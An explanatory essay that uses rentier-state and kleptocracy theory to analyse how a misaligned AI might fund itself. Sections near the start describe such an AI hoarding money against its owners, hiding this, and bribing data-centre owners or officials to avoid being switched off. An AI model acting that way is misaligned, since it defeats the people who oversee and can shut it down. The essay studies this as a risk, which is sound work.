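# How a misaligned AI could fund itself, and whether that income would free it from people as oil and aid free rulers

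## Rents, rulers and an AI with its own money

Political scientists distinguish between rulers funded by taxes and rulers funded by other sources, usually oil or foreign aid. A ruler who depends on taxes needs people to work and hand over part of what they earn, so he has reason to give them schools, courts and perhaps some say in how he governs. A ruler with an oil field needs them less, because he can still pay his soldiers even if he lets the schools decay.

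The distinction also matters to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One worry in that field is that an AI might pursue its own ends against its builders' wishes, and earn or steal the money to do so. Such a system might depend on people as much as a tax-funded government does, because people would be its customers, its bankers and the owners of its machines. Or its income might leave it about as free of them as oil leaves a sultan. Which ruler it would resemble depends on where its money comes from and who can cut off the supply.

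### Rent and the rentier state

Economists use "rent" to mean income well above what it costs to produce, earned from control of something scarce. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the “Resource Curse”?*, defines oil rents as the value of the oil minus the cost of producing it. If a barrel sells for 70 dollars and costs 10 to bring up, the remaining 60 dollars are rent, which goes to whoever controls the well. Adam Smith observed that high wages or profits raise prices, whereas high rent is the result of a high price, so the owner of the scarce thing collects the rent without having done much to cause it. Pure rent is rare, since nearly every income includes some reward for effort.

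The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the term "rentier state" in 1970, with Iran as his main case. He meant a state that depends mainly on external rent, which outsiders pay and the ruler's own subjects need not produce. Abdulla (1999) writes in *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* that such income has very little to do with the productive effort of the society as a whole.

*The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines a rentier state by four features, and many later writers use its definition. Rent predominates in the economy, which is a matter of judgement because every economy contains some rent. The rent comes from outside the country. Only a few people work to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. The government is its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s had all four features. Oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue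 and at least 95 per cent of their exports, and no more than 2 or 3 per cent of their labour force worked in producing and distributing it.

The most important requirement in this definition is that the rent come from abroad. Beblawi insists that even a very large internal rent does not make a rentier economy. If landlords live on what their tenants pay them, the money comes out of the tenants' harvest, and the rents stop if the tenants stop farming. Internal rent only moves income from a productive class to an idle one, so a ruler who lives on it must keep the farms going. External rent can support an entire economy with hardly any production at home, so a ruler who lives on it would still have an income if the farms failed.

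Income from abroad does not by itself make a country a rentier state either. Beblawi excludes a country that lives on tourism if most of its people work to generate the income, even though outsiders are paying for its beaches and climate.

He concluded from these accounts that where a government collects virtually no taxes, citizens demand much less of a say in how it governs, and the budget becomes a list of benefits to hand out. His article also appeared as a chapter in Beblawi and Luciani's *The Rentier State* (1987), where the political economist Giacomo Luciani similarly distinguished allocation states, which distribute income from abroad, from production states, which have to rely on the economy at home.

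The description still fits. Daoud (2026), in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, puts Gulf taxes at less than 5 per cent of GDP, against about 25 per cent in advanced economies. In Iraq, oil brings in 90 per cent of state income, and the government employs about 40 per cent of the workforce at twice the private sector's pay, which Daoud regards as a clumsy way of sharing out the oil money. He also applies Beblawi's test to income unrelated to oil. Aid to Jordan passes because it goes to the government for little work. The United States has pledged 1.45 billion dollars a year from 2023 to 2029, roughly 3 per cent of Jordan's GDP. The rent in the region that looks most like something an AI could have is the income from the Gulf sovereign wealth funds' foreign investments, which also passes because a small staff collects the dividends from companies overseas.

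Malik's *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* argues that the literature overstates the role of oil. It would widen the concept further to include the money that migrants send home and the rents that governments create by manipulating their own economies. Both matter in the Middle East, but neither fits Beblawi's definition, because migrants' money goes first to their families and the rents that governments create this way are internal.

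### Kleptocracy

Rulers of rentier states don't always keep the money for themselves. Kuwait's gave a good part of their oil money to their citizens. In a kleptocracy, the ruler uses the state to take the population's wealth for himself. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2003) takes as its main cases Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic. In the 1970s, between 15 and 20 per cent of the Zairian state's operating budget went directly to Mobutu, and one estimate from the early 1980s put his fortune at 5 billion dollars. "Rentier" refers to the source of a ruler's money rather than its use, so a rentier can easily be a kleptocrat too. But a kleptocrat can also live entirely on taxes, such as those paid by cocoa farmers.

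Acemoglu and colleagues wanted to explain how such men lasted so long. Mobutu ruled for 32 years and Trujillo for 31, with ruinous policies and hardly any supporters outside a narrow clique. They argue that removing a ruler takes the cooperation of several groups, and he can pay one of them to withdraw. The kleptocrat is a better model for an AI than a popular sultan is, because an AI whose goals people would reject if they knew them could not count on a loyal following either, and would have to pay for whatever support it got.

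### What a misaligned AI would want with money

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers do not write a modern system's goals into it directly. They train it by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, and the resulting goals may differ from the ones they had in mind. Suppose a company trains an AI to run an online shop at a profit, and the system ends up pursuing a larger account balance for its own sake. It would keep accumulating money after the owners had asked it to stop, and might hide that it was doing so. A system that only gets a sum wrong is unreliable rather than misaligned. Misalignment does not require malice or consciousness. People disagree about how likely it is, and theories about oil states cannot settle that question.

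Money would be useful to a misaligned AI for nearly any goal it might have. Its most basic need would be computing power, because it is software that runs on somebody's hardware. More processors and electricity would let it run more copies of itself, or run them faster. It would also need people, most of whom would want wages, to do what it could not do from inside a computer, such as signing a lease, moving a server or repairing a cooling system. Somebody will usually be able to switch off the machines, freeze an account or call the police, so the AI would need such people to leave it alone, just as rulers need acquiescence and spend heavily to get it.

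That spending is what "bribe" means in the theory of kleptocracy, and it includes government policies as well as secret payments. Acemoglu and colleagues describe how the government of Ghana taxed cocoa growers heavily while subsidising their seed and fertiliser, because it could limit the subsidies to growers who caused no trouble. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, Beblawi recounts, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the state buy land from notable families at prices hardly related to market value, to give them a stake in the new order. An AI's equivalent might be a generous contract for the owner of a data centre, or cheap services for a town whose officials had begun to ask questions. A payment is a bribe if the recipient could help to stop the payer and takes the money for not doing so, whereas paying the going rate for electricity is a running cost. An AI's bribe budget is therefore what it has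 left after running costs and investment, and a system with revenue of a billion dollars and costs of 990 million has very little to offer anyone.

### "The Intelligence Curse"

The best-known use of the rentier comparison in writing on AI concerns governments and companies. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) ask what happens to ordinary people once AI can do their work better and more cheaply. Their argument starts from two reasons that states and large firms have for looking after people. People bring in money as taxpayers and workers, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. The money explains much of what a modern state provides, since an educated population with good roads and honest courts earns more and so pays more tax. If human labour is no longer needed, that return disappears. The state then gets its revenue from taxing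 AI companies, the companies get theirs from their AI systems, and neither earns more by paying for schools.

*The Intelligence Curse* offers a rough test of whether the curse has begun: rich countries' state revenue would look more like that of oil producers, with a larger share coming from corporate taxes. In 2022 those taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect the new curse to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop their people, and because extracting oil still takes workers.

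The analogy is weaker on whether the AI's income is rent at all. Oil is scarce because of geology, but a leading AI model is scarce only because it has few rivals, and rivals can catch up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a largely automated economy in which the lasting surplus goes to the owners of the AI's intellectual property, while competition erodes the return on the robots. It notes that real competition among the leading AI developers would shrink the owners' surplus too.

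In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, and that incentives have their effect mainly in the long run. One of their historical examples is the change from bronze to iron. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and that elite ruled. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and as infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread and economic inequality fell. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions about AI in *Gradual Disempowerment* by looking at what the state needs from people. They point out that even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Automated forces would remove that check, and the state would no longer depend on taxpayers either.

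A serious objection comes from the oil states themselves. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each country had resource rents of slightly more than 8,000 dollars a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell from 263 to 109, and most of the population stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog trace the contrast to the threats that rulers faced: a ruler who has good reason to fear a revolt builds a welfare state, oil or no oil. (This is easy to overlook. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, names Oman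 among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which the mortality figures make hard to believe.)

Drago and Laine give three replies in *The Intelligence Curse*. The incentive to neglect people still exists in Oman, even if the sultan did not act on it. A regime that has bought its people off can go back to repressing them. And a state with advanced AI could detect nearly every threat early and meet an uprising with cheap autonomous drones, so its rulers would have no revolt to fear. The first reply takes little away from four decades of falling child mortality, and the reversal described in the second has not happened so far. The argument therefore depends on the surveillance and the drones. If it succeeds, that is because AI changes who can threaten whom, and not only because of where the government gets its revenue. Two rulers with the same oil income per head treated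 their people very differently, so we cannot predict from income alone how its owner will behave.

### An AI in the ruler's place

In all of this, the money belongs to people or to organisations that people run. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors of their future to stay under human control, "at least for a while". They also consider a company, a country or a self-improving AI dominating everyone else, but judge this less likely than a world of several competing powers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that humans could lose their influence without any AI system scheming to take it.

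In that comparison, AI is like the oil, a source of revenue for whoever controls it. A misaligned AI with its own income would be like the ruler, but it would have to use the money differently. A sultan who strikes oil already has guards, a police force and a title to the oil that foreign buyers recognise, and the revenue lets him keep them without taxing anyone. A misaligned AI would start with none of these. It would run on machines whose owner could turn them off, and it would have to buy much of what the sultan already had.

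An AI's income also differs from oil revenue in who pays it. A sultan sells his oil to foreigners, not to the subjects who might overthrow him. An AI's customers could be the same people who would want it shut down, or could live under the same government as those people, so whether its income is external in Beblawi's sense depends on who could cut it off. An AI that sells services to customers who can go elsewhere has to keep them satisfied, much as a ruler without oil has to keep his taxpayers working.

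## Why rulers who do not need taxes can ignore taxpayers

A ruler who depends on taxes needs his subjects to keep producing, which can restrain him even if he never asks for their consent, because a ruined country yields little tax. He may also have to make concessions to collect taxes, since people who can hide their income or refuse to pay have something to bargain with.

### A stake in what people produce

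In the 1920s the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang controlled part of China, taxed it heavily and kept much of the proceeds. Most people there seem to have preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit leader who robbed a place and moved on. The economist Mancur Olson explained why they might in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit gains nothing from what he leaves behind, so he takes all he can, and people stop producing things he could steal. A "stationary bandit" who settles down and keeps other thieves out can rob the same people every year. He gains more by taking only part of their income, as a tax, so that they keep earning it.

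He also gains by spending some of the money on public goods, such as order and roads, which benefit everyone. Olson imagines an autocrat who receives a third of any increase in national income. If a dollar he spends on a road raises national income by more than three dollars, he gets back more than he spent. He keeps building until an extra dollar of spending raises national income by only three dollars.

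McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, worked the argument out mathematically. They call the ruler's interest in his country "encompassing", because he receives a large enough share of its output to care how big that output is. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the model in a few equations. The ruler chooses a tax rate T and an amount G to spend on public goods, and tries to make

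T × Y − G

as large as possible, where Y is the country's output. Output rises with G, and it falls as T rises because taxes discourage work.

An invented example shows how this restrains him. Suppose output is (1 − T) × 40√G, where T is the tax rate and G is the ruler's spending on public goods, and he spends 25. With no tax, the country would produce 200. At a tax rate of 10 per cent, it produces 180 and he collects 18. At 50 per cent, it produces only 100, but he collects 50. At 90 per cent, people work so little that output falls to 20, and he again collects 18. So he sets the rate at 50 per cent. He also has no reason to change his spending on public goods, because a little more would raise output by twice its cost, and his half of the increase would only just cover that cost. After paying for public goods he keeps 25, and his subjects keep 50.

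That is far better for them than anarchy, but worse than living under a government that taxed only to pay for public goods. On the same assumptions, such a government would tax at 25 per cent, spend about 56, and leave people with about 169. Azfar and McGuire report that it always taxes less than the autocrat and usually provides more public goods. Olson compares the autocrat to a rancher, who waters his cattle because he means to live off them.

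This restraint also depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. If he thinks he has two years left, he gains more by seizing a factory than by taxing it for two years. A ruler who fears losing power can therefore do as much damage as a roving bandit, even if taxes are his only income.

### Getting people to pay

Taxpayers in McGuire and Olson's model can respond to a tax only by working less. Real taxpayers can also hide, move away or refuse, so a government that wants their money may have to offer something in return. Political scientists call this tax bargaining, and many use it to explain how representative government developed in early modern Europe. Wars cost kings more than they could raise from land rents and the sale of offices, so they began to tax their subjects systematically, and the subjects held out for public services and a say in government. A king who could simply take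 the money would have had less need to bargain, and Deborah Boucoyannis has objected that these accounts neglect the coercion in taxation and make it sound too much like a contract.

It is hard to show from European history that taxing people makes them more demanding, because kings chose whom to tax and may have chosen people who were already rich or restless. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, avoided this problem with an experiment in Kananga, a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015 Congo split its provinces into smaller ones, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory. Its finance minister said that revenue fell by 40 per cent. Short of money, the governor turned to an existing property tax that nobody had tried to enforce on more than a handful of commercial buildings.

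From April to December 2016, tax collectors went door to door in 253 of 431 neighbourhoods, chosen at random. They entered each owner in a register, wrote a tax number on the house and asked for payment on the spot. Most owners owed about 2 dollars, roughly a typical household's daily income. In the remaining neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry. Every fifth property in both groups received a flier about the campaign, so that news of it alone would not explain any difference between the groups. Violence later kept Weigel's survey team out of one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods for the comparison.

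The government then held five town hall meetings about taxes and spending. It also accepted anonymous evaluations of its performance, which people had to take to a locked box in the city centre. Attending a meeting or submitting an evaluation cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time, so few people would have done either just to please an interviewer.

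The campaign raised the share of owners who paid the tax from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a meeting or hand in an evaluation, a 31 per cent increase over the other neighbourhoods. Weigel measured this an average of eight months after the tax collection and saw no sign that the effect was fading.

Comments at the meetings fit tax bargaining fairly well. Most asked for better services or a more inclusive government in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhoods while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" Being on the register gave people a payment to withhold, and those on it were more likely to take part. People who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who had not, but some did, even though they had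 already given up the threat of refusing. Weigel thinks the campaign also persuaded residents that the government was more capable than they had supposed, and so more worth petitioning.

He measured what citizens demanded and what they believed about their government, but not whether they got anything in return. The provincial government was autocratic in practice, and it could have listened to them and done nothing. ICTD, a research centre on taxation in poorer countries, points out that 75 per cent of those at the meetings were men. It also asks whether taxes that people pay through higher prices, without meeting a collector, provoke weaker demands. If they do, a ruler could raise a lot of money while avoiding most of the bargaining.

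Giving people a say does not reliably bring rulers more tax either. IGC, a research centre on economic growth, reports that online town hall meetings in Sierra Leone left average tax compliance unchanged. Compliance rose by 7.4 percentage points among supporters of the mayor's party but fell by 4 points among opponents.

Other researchers have drawn people's attention to the source of public money without sending anyone a tax bill. Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia supports the idea that taxes make people more demanding. But Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson found that oil and aid money prompted much the same demands as taxes did in Ghana and Uganda. Their result counts against the common claim that people care less about money they did not pay in.

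This does not contradict Weigel, though. Most property owners in Kananga withheld their tax, but someone in Ghana who is angry about how the government spends its oil revenue cannot withhold that revenue. Oil may leave people's demands largely unchanged while taking away their means of pressing them, and the second effect is more useful to a ruler deciding whom he can ignore.

### When the money comes from elsewhere

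Suppose the ruler in the numerical example also receives 475 a year from oil. He wants to maximise T × Y − G + 475. Adding a fixed sum does not change his best choices, so he would still gain most by taxing at 50 per cent and spending 25 on public goods. If he cared only about money, he would treat his taxpayers exactly as before.

If the ruler let public goods collapse, he would lose 25, which is his whole income without oil but only a small part of the 500 he has with it. Oil therefore lets him afford to neglect people but doesn't give him a reason to, and the usual account of the rentier state tends to confuse the two.

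One possible reason is the trouble of collecting taxes. A ruler may give up the last twentieth of his income to avoid registering every house and hearing complaints about erosion. Kananga's government had barely tried to collect the property tax until its revenue fell. Once a ruler stops taxing, he also loses his stake in what people produce. By Olson's rule, a government that takes a third of any extra output gains from building a road only if the road adds more than three dollars of output for each dollar spent. At 5 per cent, about the upper limit of what Daoud found in the Gulf, the road must add more than 20 dollars. A government that takes nothing gets no tax revenue back, however much the road adds.

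A ruler may also fear what productive people could do to him. The McGuire–Olson model does not account for this fear, because nobody in it can overthrow the autocrat.

### Freedoms that help both business and revolt

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) presents a model centred on the danger of revolt. Every ruler depends on a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps him in office. In a military junta this may be a few officers, and in a democracy it is a large part of the electorate. A ruler can reward coalition members with private goods, such as inflated contracts, which only they receive, or with public goods, which reach everyone. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, because he has to pay each member separately, so rulers with large coalitions rely mainly on public goods.

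Some public goods are a mixed blessing for him. Free assembly and a free press help people to trade and to find out about markets, so they produce more and pay more tax. The same freedoms let people learn what their government is doing and organise against it. The ruler's revenue is

R + N × r × φ(g)

where R is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is what each taxpayer produces, which rises with the supply of public goods g. People rebel if

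ρ(g) × (what they would gain from a successful revolt) > k

where ρ(g) is the chance that the revolt succeeds, which also rises with g, and k is the cost to each person of taking part.

A ruler who expects a revolt can prevent it by supplying enough public goods that people have little to gain from removing him, or by banning meetings and closing newspapers so that a revolt would probably fail. The second method lowers φ(g), and therefore his tax revenue, but doesn't affect R. Censorship therefore reduces the income of a ruler with no oil much more than that of a ruler who gets nearly everything from oil.

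In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical illustration, a ruler with a coalition of fewer than 39 people has no revolt to fear, because he supplies too few public goods for anyone to organise one. With more than 662, he supplies enough to keep people satisfied. Between those sizes he is at risk of revolt, and he does better to cut public goods if his coalition is no larger than 494 and to increase them if it is larger. Dictators who reform only part of the way therefore risk revolt, because they have let people meet without giving them enough to keep them happy.

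The more oil there is, the more the average citizen would gain from a revolt, because he sees little of the oil money under a small coalition but could expect a share under a democracy. The ruler therefore has to suppress more than he would without oil. But oil also makes his supporters more dependent on him. The private goods he gives them are worth a great deal, and a supporter who backs a challenger risks losing them for good, because nobody can be sure whom the new ruler will keep on.

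A ruler may use that dependence to shrink the coalition. Less than a week after Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in July 1979, he called leading officials together and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters among them. Guards led them out one by one, and he later had 22 executed. The officials who remained cheered him when they realised they were safe.

### What the data show

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the model on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. They combined a civil liberties score, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and the openness of government tax figures into an index of the freedoms that help people organise. They counted a ruler as threatened if the combined frequency of demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had risen over the previous five years. Among threatened rulers with the smallest coalitions,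 extra oil or aid worth 10 per cent of GDP went with a fall of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the index five years later. In countries with large coalitions, neither oil nor aid made a significant difference.

They also looked at whether political institutions became more or less democratic, this time in 134 countries between 1962 and 1999. For threatened rulers with small coalitions, the same amount of oil shrank the coalition by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a small change. Aid had no significant effect on small coalitions by this measure, but it did when they used a standard index of democracy instead.

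The results support the link between oil and lost freedoms better than the model's explanation for it. According to the model, oil should affect freedoms only when a ruler feels threatened. Yet oil on its own was also associated with a decline in freedoms where unrest was falling, and the estimated effect was slightly larger there. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure of threat "primitive". It also overlaps with their measure of freedom, since a general strike counts towards both. They got similar results using only the civil liberties score, which deals with the overlap but does not improve the measure of threat.

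Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's companion paper, *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, offers better evidence on the mechanism by testing whether a freer press leads to more protest. It compares the effect of press freedom with that of major earthquakes, which can also set off protests and which no ruler can foresee or prevent. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raised protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Moving the press up one step, from "not free" to "partially free" or from "partially free" to "free", raised it slightly more, and this effect was significant in three of the four versions of the test. A small-coalition ruler who closes newspapers is therefore probably right to think them dangerous to him. In countries with large coalitions, a freer press had no such effect, presumably because people there had less reason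 to want the system overthrown.

The companion paper also comes closer to showing that threats matter. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared each country with itself over time, oil alone had no detectable effect on the size of the coalition, but oil together with growing protest made small coalitions smaller, as the model predicts. But the pattern did not appear when they replaced oil with all non-tax government revenue.

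The money seems to have helped rulers with small coalitions stay in office. Extra non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of GDP cut their risk of losing office by about half. Oil worth the same amount cut it by about 20 per cent, although that estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the paper found no significant effect for aid. None of these sources gave leaders with large coalitions the same protection. Researchers agree less about whether oil helps whole regimes last longer.

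### Sharing the money and keeping it

A ruler who can ignore taxpayers may still look after them. Kuwait's rulers did, but Equatorial Guinea's president did not. Population size explains part of the difference. Malik writes that the Gulf exporters, which had large rents and few workers of their own, bought support with generous welfare. Other Middle Eastern countries had more people and less oil money per person. Of these, Algeria and Iran put much of their oil money into state-led industry protected by high tariffs. Elsewhere, particularly in North Africa, governments protected well-connected businesses from foreign competition. This rewarded supporters without requiring oil money, because consumers paid for it through higher prices. But population size doesn't explain Equatorial Guinea, whose president could have afforded to give his people health care like Oman's.

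Whom a ruler has to satisfy matters more. Kuwait's Sheikh Abdullah overpaid notable families for their land, evidently because he thought he needed them. Eibl and Hertog argue that in Oman, fear of revolt led rulers to build a welfare state. If they are right, rulers who fear revolt also have to satisfy ordinary citizens, and this may well apply to Kuwait. A president who feels secure with the backing of a small circle has no such reason to share the income.

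This is mostly consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, whose oil-rich ruler responds to a threat by taking away freedoms that help people organise a revolt. They left public health out of their index of freedoms because clinics do little to help people organise one. A threatened ruler with enough oil can therefore have good reason to open hospitals and close newspapers in the same year. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's tests can show whether people under such a ruler are free to assemble, but they show very little about whether those people are healthy or well paid.

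A ruler who buys the whole population's support may be unable to stop. Malik notes that Middle Eastern governments kept up their spending on subsidies and public jobs to a surprising degree even when oil prices fell. Once everyone expects the money, cutting it off may provoke the revolt that the ruler was paying to avoid. It would be much cheaper to pay only the one group whose support a revolt would need.

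## How outside income pays for the bribe that stops a revolt

Paying off one group protects a ruler only if a revolt cannot succeed without that group. Acemoglu and colleagues built their model of kleptocracy around this condition. The model has two groups of producers, say farmers and herders, and neither can remove the ruler alone. Together they can replace him with a democracy that collects no taxes and divides the income from natural resources equally between them. Both groups would be better off under this democracy, but in the model they never try to bring it about.

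### The order of moves

They never try because the ruler can make an offer after one group has proposed a revolt and before the other has replied. Each period runs as follows:

1. The ruler announces a tax rate for each group and any payment he will make to it.
2. Either group may propose removing him. If neither does, his policy takes effect.
3. If the farmers propose it, the ruler can make a new offer, with new taxes and payments for both groups, before the herders answer.
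4. The herders then decide. If they join the farmers, the country becomes a democracy and stays one. If they refuse, the ruler remains and his new offer takes effect.
5. People choose how much to work, pay their taxes and spend what they have left.

The ruler's best offer to the herders is to stop taxing them and give them his outside income plus as much tax as he can collect from the farmers, keeping nothing for himself that period. If this is enough, the herders refuse to join the revolt and the farmers gain nothing. The farmers can foresee this, so they don't propose a revolt. The herders don't either, because the ruler could make the same offer to the farmers.

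The pivotal group is whichever one has to answer the proposal. Because the ruler could bribe either group in that position, he can exploit both at once. Each period, the money he could offer deters a challenge, so he never has to pay the bribe and spends the money on himself. If he has been keeping taxes low to prevent unrest, he also punishes a failed challenge by raising the challengers' taxes to the maximum.

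### What the bribe has to beat

The herders will refuse to join a revolt if the bribe is worth more to them than democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues measure a group's well-being in one period by its income minus the burden of the work it does:

U = [ω(1 − τ)]^(1+η) / (1 + η) + T

Here ω is the group's productivity, τ is its tax rate, and T is any payment it receives from the ruler. The elasticity of labour, η, measures how strongly work responds to take-home pay. If η is 1, a 10 per cent cut in take-home pay makes people work 10 per cent less.

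Suppose both groups have a productivity of 1 and an elasticity of 1. Each group's well-being is (1 − τ)²/2 + T. An untaxed group produces 1, but its well-being is 0.5 because work is a burden. The ruler collects τ(1 − τ) from each group, which is highest at a tax rate of 50 per cent. At that rate he gets 0.25 from each group, and its well-being falls to 0.125.

He may also have two kinds of outside income. F is money that stops when his rule ends, such as aid a foreign government gives him personally. Z is money his successors would inherit, such as income from a copper mine. If the herders refuse to join the revolt, they get their untaxed well-being of 0.5 this period, plus the 0.25 he takes from the farmers, plus all of Z and F. From the next period on, he taxes them at 50 per cent again, and they get 0.125. If they join, they get 0.5 + Z/2 in every period.

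The comparison therefore depends on β, the discount factor, which says how much a group values next period's income against this period's. An income of 1 in every period from the next one on is worth β/(1 − β) today. That is 1.5 if β is 0.6, and 9 if β is 0.9. The ruler can tax both groups at the maximum if

0.75 + Z + F + 0.125 × β/(1 − β) ≥ (0.5 + Z/2) / (1 − β)

The left side is the value of taking the bribe, and the right side is the value of democracy. Multiplying both sides by 1 − β gives

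(1 − β)(0.75 + Z + F) + 0.125β ≥ 0.5 + Z/2

For other productivities ω and elasticities η, the 0.5 in these conditions becomes ω^(1+η)/(1 + η). The revenue from the other group, which was 0.25, becomes that expression times (η/(1 + η))^η. The well-being of a fully taxed group, which was 0.125, becomes the same expression times (η/(1 + η))^(1+η). The tax rate that raises the most revenue is 1/(1 + η).

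A ruler with no natural resources, whose subjects have a β of 0.6, can impose maximum taxes on both groups if F is at least 0.3125. If F is exactly 0.3125, his offer would give the herders 1.0625 now, and their later periods under his rule are worth another 0.1875 to them. The total, 1.25, equals what they would get from democracy.

If β is 0.9, the ruler needs outside income F of at least 3.125, which is more than the 2 the whole country would produce without taxes. Patient people, those with a high β, require a larger bribe because they would be giving up a permanent democracy for a payment that lasts one period. If β is 0.4 or less, the ruler needs no outside income, because he can take enough from one group to bribe the other.

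### Money that ends with the ruler and money that successors inherit

Collecting the terms in the condition shows how differently the two kinds of income work:

0.25 − 0.625β + (1 − β)F + (½ − β)Z ≥ 0

F always helps the ruler, because 1 − β is always positive. He can offer the money to the pivotal group, and nobody would receive it after his removal. Z, the income from the copper mine, helps him tax people heavily only if β is below ½. The herders can have all of Z once if they stay loyal, or half of it in every period if they revolt. If β is above ½, half in every period is worth more to them, so a larger mine adds more to the reward for a revolt than to the bribe the ruler can pay.

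So without F, no amount of Z lets the ruler impose maximum taxes on both groups if β is 0.6 or 0.9. If β is 0.45, a Z of 0.625 is enough.

(These figures come from the paper's earlier equations. Its printed summary condition has 0.25 − 0.5β where those equations imply 0.25 − 0.625β, so it appears to have lost a term. The journal version by Acemoglu and colleagues prints it the same way, although the condition for unequal groups keeps the term in both versions. On the printed condition, F would need to reach only 0.125 at β = 0.6 and 2 at β = 0.9. The effects of F and Z do not change.)

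If a ruler's outside income is too small to prevent a revolt at maximum taxes, he lowers taxes until the pivotal group would accept his offer. If abolishing taxes is not enough, he pays people. In this model he always stays in power as long as F is not negative, and outside income determines how much he can take while he rules. F would be negative if foreign donors promised a democracy more than they gave him.

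The table shows what he can take in the example when there is no outside income, when F is 2, and when Z is 2.

| Outside income | Tax rate if β = 0.45 | Ruler keeps | Tax rate if β = 0.6 | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.47 | 18% | 0.30 |
| F = 2 | 50% | 2.50 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Z = 2 | 50% | 2.50 | 0%, and he pays each group 0.17 | 1.67 |

If β is 0.6, a ruler with foreign aid taxes people at 50 per cent, but a ruler with an equally valuable mine abolishes taxes and shares out some of the proceeds. The country with the mine resembles Kuwait more than Zaire. Its ruler is still much richer than he would be without the mine, so "Z does not help" means only that it doesn't help him take more from his subjects.

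Aid also increases what the ruler takes from his own people. At β = 0.6, raising aid (F) from 0 to 0.3125 lets him raise the tax rate from 18 to 50 per cent. The country's output falls from 1.63 to 1, but his income rises from 0.30 to 0.81, a gain of 0.51, which is more than the aid itself. This happens because people in this model can overthrow him, and the aid pays for the threat that stops them. In McGuire and Olson's model nobody could overthrow the ruler, so a fixed sum from abroad left his best tax rate unchanged.

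A kleptocrat who keeps taxes low for fear of revolt can use outside money to pay the bribe that prevents one, and then raise taxes. In the usual account of a rentier state, outside money instead lets the ruler stop collecting taxes, which may be true of a sultan with little fear of revolt.

Whether β is usually above or below ½ matters a great deal for Z. Acemoglu and colleagues think values below ½ are more relevant, partly because countries rich in natural resources seem prone to kleptocracy. This is weak support because they are inferring people's patience from the pattern the model is supposed to explain. They also point out that a period need not be a year. But someone who values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's has a β below ½ only if a period lasts about 14 years. The ruler's offer also lasts one period, so the herders would have to trust him for that long.

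Poverty or danger could make people much less patient than that. The bribe may also go to a politician who speaks for the group and who may have his own reasons to want the money now.

### Mobutu's Zaire

Mobutu took power in the Congo in a 1965 coup, as Acemoglu and colleagues recount. He came from a small ethnic group, and his inner circle was mostly relatives and people from his home region. The country had about 200 ethnic groups, and no class or region was strong enough to check his power. He kept the army weak because he could not rely on it.

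Mobutu made every prominent person's position depend on him. Nguza Karl-i-Bond, for example, was an opponent in the 1960s and became Mobutu's foreign minister in the 1970s. In 1977 the regime accused him of treason and sentenced him to death. Two years later Mobutu released him and made him prime minister. By 1981 Nguza was in exile, where he became known for a book about the regime, and by 1985 he was back in favour as ambassador to the United States.

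Others had similar careers. In the regime's first decade, 29 of its 212 leading figures went straight from office to prison, and Mobutu removed another 26 for disloyalty or dishonesty. Few stayed in prison long, and those who showed repentance could hope for another post. A politician thinking of joining a plot therefore had to consider what Mobutu might offer him and the other plotters.

Mobutu's case fits the model only loosely. In the model, the ruler must be able to bribe an entire group of producers but never actually pays, whereas Mobutu constantly bribed individual politicians. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that adding uncertainty to the model would produce actual challenges and punishments. Buying a group's leaders must also cost far less than buying everyone in it, so the example may overstate what a ruler like Mobutu had to pay.

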